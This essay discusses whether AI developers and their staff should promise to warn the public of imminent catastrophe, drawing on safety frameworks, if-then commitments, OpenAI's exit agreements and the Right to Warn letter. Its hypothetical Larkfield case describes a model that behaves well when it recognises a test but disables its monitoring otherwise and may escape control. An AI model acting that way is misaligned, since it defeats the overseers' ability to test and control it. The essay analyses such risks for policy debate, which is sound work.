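# Should AI developers commit to warning the public when catastrophe looks imminent and governments do not act?

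## What a public alarm is and when it would be a last resort

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence say it could cause a catastrophe: mass death, damage on a national or global scale, or people losing control of AI systems. Some add that no single company can prevent this. These companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. The frameworks rely on governments to regulate and on rivals to take similar care. If governments and rivals do not do this, what should a company or its employees do? In particular, should they promise in advance to warn the public?

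Larkfield is a hypothetical frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models. Its safety team is testing a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The model follows its instructions when it can recognise that it is being tested, but it switches off its monitoring in some tests that it cannot recognise. The team concludes that the next model, which is larger and already in training, may escape human control within months. Larkfield's chief executive takes the results to the government, where officials ask for a second briefing but take no action. Two rivals are training models about as large as Larkfield's next one.

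### What counts as a public alarm

A public alarm is a deliberate statement to the general public that a catastrophe is likely and near, made to prompt action. An AI company's chief executive would be giving one if she called a press conference to say this. A leaked memo would not qualify, because the company did not mean to publish it. Neither would a private briefing to senators or a forecast that AI might go badly some day.

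Developers already publish a good deal about danger, but most of it is not a public alarm. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of Claude's developer, Anthropic, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. Under the same rule, Larkfield might have to publish an analysis of the model it is testing within a month, but nothing yet about the model still in training. The policy comes closest to an alarm in a clause that applies when Anthropic judges the industry's overall risk to be high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks anyway. Anthropic must then describe its past efforts to raise public awareness and encourage regulation, which could have been prominent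 or barely visible.

General advocacy is addressed to the public, as an alarm would be, but it usually lacks an alarm's urgency. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* recalls a 2023 open letter that called on every AI lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter did not report that a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe.

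Incident reports differ from a public alarm because they go to an authority and describe something that has already happened. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says his company supported laws in California, New York and Illinois as part of a push for transparency. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. Larkfield is worried about something that has not happened yet, so an incident report would not cover it.

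Whistleblowing is the practice most similar to a public alarm. *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot 2022) describes a whistleblower as someone who comes across wrongdoing at work and reports it internally, to a supervisory authority or to the public, in order to end a harmful policy. Larkfield may have broken no rule, but one could still call it wrong to carry on training. The textbook definition in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* covers moral as well as legal wrongdoing, so an engineer who went to the press might be both blowing the whistle and giving a public alarm. The chief executive could hardly be a whistleblower on that definition, because it requires contacting someone she has no authority to contact, and a chief executive can normally speak for her company to whomever she likes.

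### Catastrophic, imminent, and nobody acting

A last resort is a step someone takes only after internal and government channels have failed, or when there is no time to use them. A public alarm would be a last resort when the developer believes the risk is catastrophic, the danger is imminent, and governments are not acting. People with the same information could disagree about each of these conditions.

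It is hard to say what a company believes when its people disagree. Larkfield's safety team is convinced, its chief executive may be half convinced, and the head of products may think the tests were artificial. Real companies have such gaps too. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI was describing its progress in automating research while its chief scientist warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that executives voice stronger fears in private than they do to the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) found that the leadership of the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not discuss extreme risks at all at the time, which leaves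 outsiders no statements from which to judge its beliefs.

Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, must also approve the report when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing. This rule is workable, but the people whose judgement counts may have a great deal to lose by announcing what they believe.

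Even if Larkfield's team were candid, it would probably still struggle to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In the changelog for the framework, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It has since redefined that threshold more than once. The July 2026 version depends on whether AI is doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

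The team's finding that the next model "may" escape also leaves the probability unclear, since it could mean a 5% chance or a 95% chance. Someone who finds a 5% chance of mass death intolerable will want the public warned well before catastrophe is likely. An honest warning at that point would have to state the odds, which would make it less forceful.

Predictions differ on how imminent the danger is. In September 2026 Amodei warned that, if companies did not give safeguards more time, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing the internet within a year and perhaps within six months, according to Associated Press' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026). Coxon spoke of the end of the decade. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 above 60%, according to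 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), but his estimate is for a capability and gives little indication of when a disaster would follow.

Whether a danger is imminent probably depends less on how far away it is than on whether anyone could finish responding before it arrives. Amodei thinks Congress can take several years to act. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark point out that the inspection systems behind arms treaties took decades to build. A danger five years away is therefore already imminent if only a treaty would help, while one six months away may not be if a regulator can block a release within a week.

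A developer that waits for unmistakable evidence of danger could get it too late to use, because AI capabilities are advancing quickly. Favaro and Clark put the doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can reliably complete at about four months; at that rate, the length grows eightfold in a year. Anthropic also warned in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that signs of a really bad situation "may be sudden and hard to spot". But acting on early evidence will lead to more false alarms.

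Amodei's June 2026 essay is the best-known case of a developer describing governments as too slow. He compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree, and he worries that early policy steps are "at least a year out of step" with the technology. He grants that legislators often have good reason to be slow, because governments hold grave powers. Near the end, however, he describes Treebeard and his forest as "waking up". He evidently did not think the time for a last resort had come, since he asked for mandatory testing modeled on aviation safety and left harsher measures for later. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described his proposals as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

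The same month showed that Washington could act quickly when it wanted to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* recounts that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. This was government action, but restricting who may use a model does little about a model that its own developer cannot control. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the government response during the framework's first years as "nonzero but painfully slow at best". A response that slow can be hard to distinguish from inaction.

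Inaction is easier to judge against a specific request. Suppose Larkfield had asked officials to halt every training run above a certain size, and had explained why it needed an answer within six weeks. Silence after six weeks would be inaction. So would a bill stuck in committee, if the danger will not wait for the vote. A classified review that Larkfield cannot see is harder to judge, and a company in a hurry could easily mistake it for inaction. Officials may also be idle because the industry has reassured them. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, describes frequent encounters with policymakers who think the companies have AI under control and with people in the industry who say that regulation will fix the problem, so each side is waiting for the other to deal with it.

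### Why the question arises for AI

Many industries know more about their own hazards than the public does, but AI developers are unusual because the most important evidence concerns products they have not yet released. Favaro and Clark argue that public tests cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that showing this requires evidence from inside the companies. Their example is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, which outsiders could not know until the company disclosed it.

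A developer that becomes alarmed also cannot make its rivals slow down. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally pledged to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that pledge with commitments that depend on where its competitors stand, reasoning that if careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace. Favaro and Clark similarly argue that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many of his peers feel their companies are "trapped in a race" (quoted in Choe (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*). Speaking publicly is one of the few things a company in that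 position can do alone that might change what the others do.

Outsiders would struggle to check a developer's warning. Anthropic plans to have independent reviewers read its Risk Reports with few or no redactions and publish their comments, but its framework calls this "an experiment" because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. If Larkfield announced that its next model might escape, most listeners would have to take the company's word for it, and some would suspect that the announcement was meant to advertise the model.

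Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human work, would shorten all of these timetables. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, while Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) is sceptical of the whole idea.

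### Who speaks, and whether they must

A public warning that Larkfield has promised to give differs from one that an engineer there decides to give, even if the wording is the same. The company would commit in advance to warn the public if a specified condition, called a trigger, were met. It can publish its own test results and stop training to show that it is serious. The engineer decides only once the problem has arisen, perhaps alone and with incomplete information, while bound by a confidentiality agreement and at risk of losing their job. A company's promise is more credible, though, if its staff can tell the public when the company breaks it.

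Anthropic has gone some way towards committing to a public alarm. In 2023 it wrote that, if AI safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, its role would be to gather the evidence and "to sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. This statement of intent set no trigger or deadline. Anthropic's current framework rules out non-disparagement agreements (contracts in which employees promise not to criticise the company) that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. It also protects people who report breaches of it. If such a report proves sound and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic will notify its board and "may" notify the public.

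That "may" makes it permissible to warn the public, but a duty would also make it wrong to stay silent. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed conditions for whistleblowing that help to separate the two, which TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* lists. On his account, an employee may go public when the organisation will do serious harm to the public, she has told her superior to no effect, and she has tried the other internal channels as far as the danger allows. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* presents these as conditions of permission. For a duty, De George also requires evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer, and good reason to think that speaking will prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice. Boot raises the possibility that whistleblowing is admirable but beyond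 the call of duty, given how often employers demote, bully or fire the people who do it.

De George wrote about individuals, but his scheme also applies to Larkfield if the government takes the place of the superior. Permission then looks fairly easy to establish, because the harm would be enormous and the company has reported it as far up as it can. A duty is harder to show, because the impartial observer cannot examine the model and nobody knows whether a frightened public would get the training runs stopped in time. Not all advocates have asked for a duty. The current and former AI company employees who signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) wanted the freedom to warn. When Amodei writes of "my duty as an AI leader", he means being open about risks, which is much less than a duty to raise an alarm.

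People who have thought about cases like Larkfield's divide into roughly five camps. The first wants companies to promise in advance that they will warn the public. The second thinks employees have a right, and sometimes a duty, to speak out. A third, more cautious camp would warn governments but not the public. The fourth, made up of critics of the industry, sees such warnings as hype or as a bid for favourable rules. The fifth says a company that believes its own warning should stop building the technology it is warning about. Much of their disagreement depends on four questions that evidence can help answer: whether governments and rivals act on a warning, how much harm a false alarm does, whether an alarm speeds up the race, and whether the law protects the person who gives it.

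## The view that companies should promise in advance to warn the public

People who want companies to promise a public alarm can point out that Anthropic has already half-promised one. In *Core views on AI safety*, it said it would sound the alarm in a pessimistic scenario, where nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. *Core views on AI safety* also describes optimistic and intermediate scenarios, in which advanced AI is easier to make safe. In an optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely enough, and the main remaining dangers are familiar ones such as deliberate misuse. In an intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right course might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught up.

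Besides setting no trigger, Anthropic also did not say who in the company would decide that it was in a pessimistic scenario. Its intended audience, "the world's institutions", could mean every parliament and newspaper or a few officials in a closed meeting. The scenarios also describe how hard AI safety is as a whole, which is not quite what a company like Larkfield needs to know. Larkfield's team has discovered that one model evades its monitoring and that the next may escape, not that AI safety is unsolvable. Researchers could make steady progress on a solvable problem and still lose control of a particular model because they ran out of time.

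Amodei has since come closer to stating a condition. In a podcast interview in July 2025, he said he would publicly call on everyone to stop building models if they became much more powerful while the techniques for aligning them (making them reliably do what their developers intend) stayed the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that he believes safe AI is possible and that Anthropic would stop if it ever thought otherwise. Both statements describe what Amodei himself expects to happen, and a successor could ignore them.

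### The case for promising early

The first argument for a promise is that if Larkfield's next model escapes and causes a catastrophe, most of the victims will be people who never used its products, owned its shares or agreed to the risk. Most of us would expect the operator of a cracking dam to warn the town downstream, even if the operator had already told a ministry. The comparison is imperfect because the town can evacuate, while nobody can move out of reach of an AI system loose on the internet. But the public can put pressure on the people who are able to stop the training runs. The public therefore has a strong claim to know, though how much a warning helps will depend on whether that pressure works.

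The company also holds most of the evidence, and gathering it is part of Anthropic's reason for building frontier models. In 2023 Anthropic argued that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of this would be essential, and that it expected such evidence to come only from work on large models. A company that builds risky systems partly to learn how risky they are has a weak excuse for keeping what it learns to itself. Amodei now argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of AI developers and of the societies that govern AI. Those societies cannot choose well if only one company knows about the danger.

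A warning from the company may also be easier to believe than one from its critics. American courts normally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they believed them to be true. A company's announcement that its flagship model may escape human control seems similar, because it could drive away customers and lower the share price. This reasoning fails if the announcement is good for business. In Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky worries that people most easily conclude from hype that AI is powerful and scary, so they should be the ones to build it. Larkfield's warning would be more convincing if the company paused its own training first, and a promise could require that.

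It is also much easier to promise early. Before any model has failed a test, nobody knows whose model will fail or when, so a company gives up little by promising. Once Larkfield has its results, an alarm could cost it billions, and some investors, customers and employees with shares will prefer another round of tests. Karnofsky argues that an earlier commitment makes a company more likely to do the right thing for humanity when that conflicts with profit. Some of the preparations he recommends would make an alarm promise easier to keep. A company can choose investors and staff who accept that it may act against its profits. It can also adopt a legal form that gives its directors more freedom, since shareholders might sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a lucrative model that could cause a global catastrophe.

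The companies' plans also leave a gap, because they depend on others cooperating. Anthropic says that its recommendations for the whole industry would probably work best if third parties governed every relevant developer, and that it cannot commit to following them alone. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly says that some of its safeguards will protect society only if all the relevant organisations provide similar protection. In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause in AI development, but only if well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). These positions are reasonable, because one company cannot make the whole industry safe. But if others do not cooperate, advocates of a promise think the company should at least say so publicly, which it can do without anyone's agreement.

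A promise might help even if it is never carried out. If officials know that Larkfield will go public after a request has gone unanswered for six weeks, they have an added reason to answer. Some would resent this as a threat and might try to stop Larkfield from speaking. But if people trusted the promise, they could also infer from the company's silence that it had not found a danger of the kind it had promised to announce.

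### If-then commitments

A suitable format for such a promise already exists. Karnofsky, who helped to develop it in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay releasing or even developing the model until they are. Karnofsky calls the capability a tripwire. His main example is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. The developer would then release the model only in ways that reliably kept users from getting such advice, and would store it where terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it. A developer that could not do these things should not even keep a copy of the model.

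If-then commitments are attractive partly because people who disagree about the future can still agree on them. Those who think a capability is decades away expect to give up little by making the promise. This should also make it easier to agree on a promise to warn the public. Larkfield's head of products, who suspects that the tests were artificial, could still have agreed two years earlier to announce a danger that seemed unlikely to arise. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

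In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain what it would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies also promised to tell the public how they were carrying this out, unless doing so would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, as appropriate. The companies did not promise to urgently warn governments or the public about a danger that a company could not control.

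### What the safety frameworks offer now

The frameworks that companies have published contain many more if-then commitments than promises to warn the public. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve of these policies, including xAI's Risk Management Framework, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Capability thresholds were one of the common elements. Meta has since announced a more rigorous version of its framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI (2026) added a document about legal compliance, but said that its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI plans to publish its reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model.

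The table sets out some of the disclosures that four developers' frameworks provide for. Meta's entries come from Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Developer | Who is to hear | What, and under what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The public | A Risk Report every three to six months; an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed |
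| Anthropic | Policymakers | Advice on detecting and responding to the worst threats, if models can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons |
| OpenAI, according to The Decoder | The public | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with each new model launch |
| Google | Governments, among others | It "may engage" them "where appropriate" to inform how it develops and deploys models |
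| Meta | The public | A preparedness report in connection with each frontier release, with a prompt update if circumstances materially change the risk assessment |
| Meta | "Relevant authorities" | A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, "as appropriate"; faster updates after an "unprecedentedly rapid increase" in relevant capabilities |

None of these clauses requires a developer to announce that a catastrophe may be near. Most of the public disclosures are made at product launches or on a schedule, so they would help little with Larkfield's next model, which the company is still training and may never sell. Meta's faster updates are closer to a warning, but they apparently go to the authorities, and Meta decides when reporting to them is appropriate.

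Anthropic has committed to acknowledging in its Risk Reports when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the existing risks from rivals' systems. A frank Risk Report could therefore contain nearly everything a public warning would, but deep in a long technical document that few people outside the field will read.

### What an alarm promise could look like

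An alarm promise would keep the familiar "if" and add another "then". Karnofsky has suggested that companies decide in advance whom they would notify if they came to believe they were building very powerful, dangerous models. Larkfield's answer might read like this:

> If tests suggest at least a one-in-ten chance that a model we are training will escape our control, we will pause its training and ask the government in writing for the action we think necessary. If the government has not taken that action within six weeks, or if we expect the danger sooner than that, we will tell the public within 72 hours. We will publish our test results, our estimate of the odds, the views of staff who disagree, and our request to the government. We will leave out anything that would help someone copy or misuse the model. Three people with no financial stake in the company will decide by majority vote whether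 these conditions hold.

The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, since the right threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. The rest of the wording is meant to fill the gaps Anthropic left in 2023. It specifies in advance what triggers a warning, who decides, who is warned, which evidence the public will see and by when. Publishing the dissent matters because a company that releases only its most alarmed view will look foolish at best if the dissenters turn out to be right.

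Suppose Larkfield had adopted this promise two years ago. The safety team must now estimate the probability that the next model will escape, rather than report only that it "may". The team argues for two days and settles on 20%, although one member says 5% and another 60%. The panel accepts that this is above the threshold, so Larkfield pauses the training run. The six-week period does not start with Larkfield's earlier briefings, because the chief executive described the danger to officials without requesting any specific action. She now asks them in writing to halt every training run above a certain size. The officials hold the second briefing in the third week and then order all three companies to file monthly safety reports.

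In the sixth week, the chief executive wants to treat the order for monthly reports as progress and wait another month. The panel votes two to one that the reports are not what Larkfield asked for. Larkfield's two rivals are still training models about as large as its own. Within three days, Larkfield announces that it has paused a model it thinks had a one-in-five chance of escaping, that two other companies may be approaching the same point, and that the government has not stopped them.

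The promise means that somebody must decide by a known date, and a half-convinced chief executive cannot put the matter off by calling another meeting. The judgement is still hard, and a different panel might have given the government its extra month. The promise also changes the default. Larkfield now speaks unless two of the three panel members find that the conditions do not hold, whereas without the promise someone would have had to persuade its leaders to speak.

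A promise to warn the public matters more at a company whose leader would rather say nothing, and outsiders may not find out which companies those are until it is too late. A sceptic might think promises are unnecessary because executives already speak up without them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for example, Amodei called for the industry to slow down although no rule obliged him to, but he also chose when to speak and how strongly to word it.

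### Triggers that nobody can measure

A promise to raise the alarm is of little use if nobody can tell when its condition has been met, and existing frameworks suggest this can be hard. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In Anthropic's example, if developers normally combine a threefold increase in computing power with a threefold improvement in algorithms, the gain is ninefold, and at double the pace it would be about 81-fold. Even with this numerical example, in July 2026 the company had to settle whether the threshold would be met if AI did a great deal to speed up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress had slowed, and it decided that it would not.

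Karnofsky notes in the Carnegie Endowment primer that a model may look harmless in tests because the testers failed to draw out its full abilities, or dangerous because it had memorised similar tasks. Larkfield's model also behaves better when it recognises a test. Experts would therefore have to judge whether the one-in-ten threshold in Larkfield's promise had been met, and a company that wanted to stay silent could find an expert whose estimate was just below it.

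One reply is to reverse the burden of proof. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require a positive case that each model was far enough from its thresholds. An alarm could work the same way. Larkfield would go public if its outside reviewers had not accepted an argument for the next model's safety by a fixed date. Anyone could check whether the reviewers had signed, although the reviewers could be wrong.

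This would make the trigger much clearer, but it would also weaken the message from "a catastrophe is likely and near" to "we cannot show that this model is safe". Companies might have to issue the weaker message often, and the public might then stop listening. A company could use both tests, publishing a plain notice when it cannot show that a model is safe and warning of catastrophe only when it has positive evidence of danger.

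### Companies that rewrite their promises

A company can revise a promise that it wrote itself. Anthropic issued nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some of the changes were small. A 2024 review found that Anthropic had finished a set of evaluations three days later than its three-month interval allowed. The next version extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed testing. It also replaced a fixed sixfold safety buffer with a more general requirement, after the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer.

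Anthropic also changed the policy's central commitment. In May 2025 it still described its framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. After the company made this commitment depend on its competitors in February 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that it had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

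OpenAI has loosened its commitments as well. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. According to The Decoder, the same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not rise. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version's clearer structure but complained that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

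Revisions can also tighten a policy. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the April 2026 version tracks some risks earlier and sets a higher security standard against misuse. Still, the record shows that a developer can change a central promise when it becomes hard to keep, which is when a promise to warn the public would matter.

Supporters of a promise have a fairly good answer to concerns about incentives. Anthropic objects that if one company paused alone, careless rivals would take the lead, but this objection applies much less to warning the public. A company that issues a warning can keep its researchers and computing power, and a warning about the whole industry may slow its rivals as much as itself. The objection does apply to the six-week pause in Larkfield's promise, so a company worried about falling behind might shorten the pause or leave it out. Its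 warning would then require less sacrifice and would probably be less convincing.

Companies could also make the promise harder to withdraw. Anthropic can change its framework with its board's approval and need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so in principle it could drop a commitment on the same day it announces the change. Larkfield could instead require six months' notice of any change and exempt models already in training from it, so that nobody could weaken the promise after seeing the test results. Karnofsky would probably resist anything much stricter. He thinks such commitments should generally be non-binding, because it is hard to predict the future in enough detail to write binding ones. That is a better argument for keeping the threshold flexible than for letting the company decide whether the panel meets.

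### A decider who profits from silence

The people who judge the danger are often also responsible for the product. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model for deployment. Under a reporting procedure that Meta is developing, employees' reports of catastrophic danger would ultimately go to both of them and to an internal governance team. Even an honest person who has spent a year preparing a launch, and whose wealth depends on it, will tend to find the reassuring interpretation of a test more persuasive.

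Larkfield's panel is meant to deal with this, and parts of such an arrangement already exist. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with employee-like access. But independent people have biases too. Panel members with no shares to lose might gain fame from an alarm and suffer little if it proved false, so Larkfield would need to publish their votes and reasons too.

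Events in November 2026 suggest that commercial pressure does not always stop companies from disclosing bad news. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that Anthropic disclosed that it had activated part of its safety framework just before its stock market debut. This is weak evidence of unusual candour, because companies about to sell shares also have legal reasons to disclose such news.

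A more telling decision came later that month, when Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause presumably cost the company sales. But its leaders chose both to pause and to announce it, so the episode is weak evidence of what a company would do if its leaders wanted to keep a danger quiet.

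In that case Larkfield's promise has an obvious weakness, because the panel can act only on results it receives. Executives who wanted to avoid an alarm could call the failed tests preliminary and never send the panel the results. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to hide a finding once it is in a report. Before then, only the staff who ran the tests might know that the company should already have warned the public.

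## The view that staff have a right, and sometimes a duty, to warn

Suppose Larkfield's executives do keep the failed tests from the panel. An engineer who ran some of them asks her manager and then the head of safety why. Both say the results are preliminary. The second camp thinks she should be free to tell the public what she knows, and some of its members think that at some point she has a duty to.

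This camp's best-known statement is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which 13 people signed in June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the statement. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have little obligation to share it and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They wrote that current and former employees are among the few people who can hold these companies accountable until governments oversee them effectively. They did not allege that any particular model was dangerous.

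### OpenAI's exit agreements

Less than three weeks before the letter, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on an agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from ever criticising the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it, according to a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign could lose the vested equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Employees also had to decide fairly quickly, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

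Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, had refused. VentureBeat reported that he resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, and that he was willing to give up his equity to say so. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity at nearly $2 million.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Days later, leaked documents suggested that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Executives sometimes sign papers without reading them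 closely, but an employee with millions at stake could not safely assume that had happened here. OpenAI then said it would not enforce the agreements.

William Saunders, another signatory, had worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years and had planned to leave quietly, but the agreements changed his mind. He pointed out that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the internal group that advises on model safety, then pressed that person to sign away the right to discuss the dispute with the public or the government. At Larkfield, such an agreement could silence the team member who put the chance of escape at 60%.

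### The four principles

The letter asked companies to commit to four principles. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with benefits a person had already earned. This principle would have ruled out OpenAI's exit agreement, and it would protect the engineer's equity but not her job.

Under the second principle, a company would give staff an anonymous way to report concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Staff must be able to verify that the process is anonymous, so that they need not trust the company's word. Anonymity is hard to provide in a small team. If only four people ran Larkfield's tests, its executives could probably guess who had complained about the tests.

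The third would have the company support open criticism and let staff raise concerns about risks with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets. The engineer could tell a journalist that she fears Larkfield will lose control of its next model, but she would not be allowed to explain how the company's monitoring system works.

The fourth principle goes furthest because it covers confidential information. A company would promise not to retaliate against people who publish such information about risks, but only "after other processes have failed". The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if there is one. The engineer would have to take the test results to the board, a regulator and an outside body before she published them. This requirement would probably have changed little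 for most whistleblowers. A journalist who has worked with many of them writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that they usually raise a concern informally, more than once, and then try an official channel before they approach the media.

The condition is vague because the signatories did not say how long a process can take before it has failed, or who decides whether it is adequate. They also wrote that staff should remain free to go to the public as long as no adequate process exists. By their account, many AI employees in 2024 therefore did not have to wait before going public.

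### What the companies have adopted

OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to its existing anonymous hotline and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. A spokesperson also warned that unauthorised disclosures could help malicious actors, including countries trying to overtake the United States in AI. Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not respond to the magazine.

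In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic followed in December 2025, but its published policy covers only suspected breaches of its safety framework. Reports go to the officer in charge of the framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The Initiative is a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that xAI had a policy but kept it private. In January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published theirs, according to the Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

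OpenAI's revised policy of January 2026, the most comprehensive of those available, lets staff report anonymously and tells them they may take a concern to any outside authority without informing the company (OpenAI, 2026). But it lists leaking to the media as an example of misconduct. A post introducing the policy explains that the company's confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in a protected disclosure (a report that the law forbids an employer to punish) (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has accepted much of what the letter asked for on anonymity and regulators, but not its fourth principle. An appendix for staff in the European Union comes closer, because it acknowledges that the law there may protect someone who goes public when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

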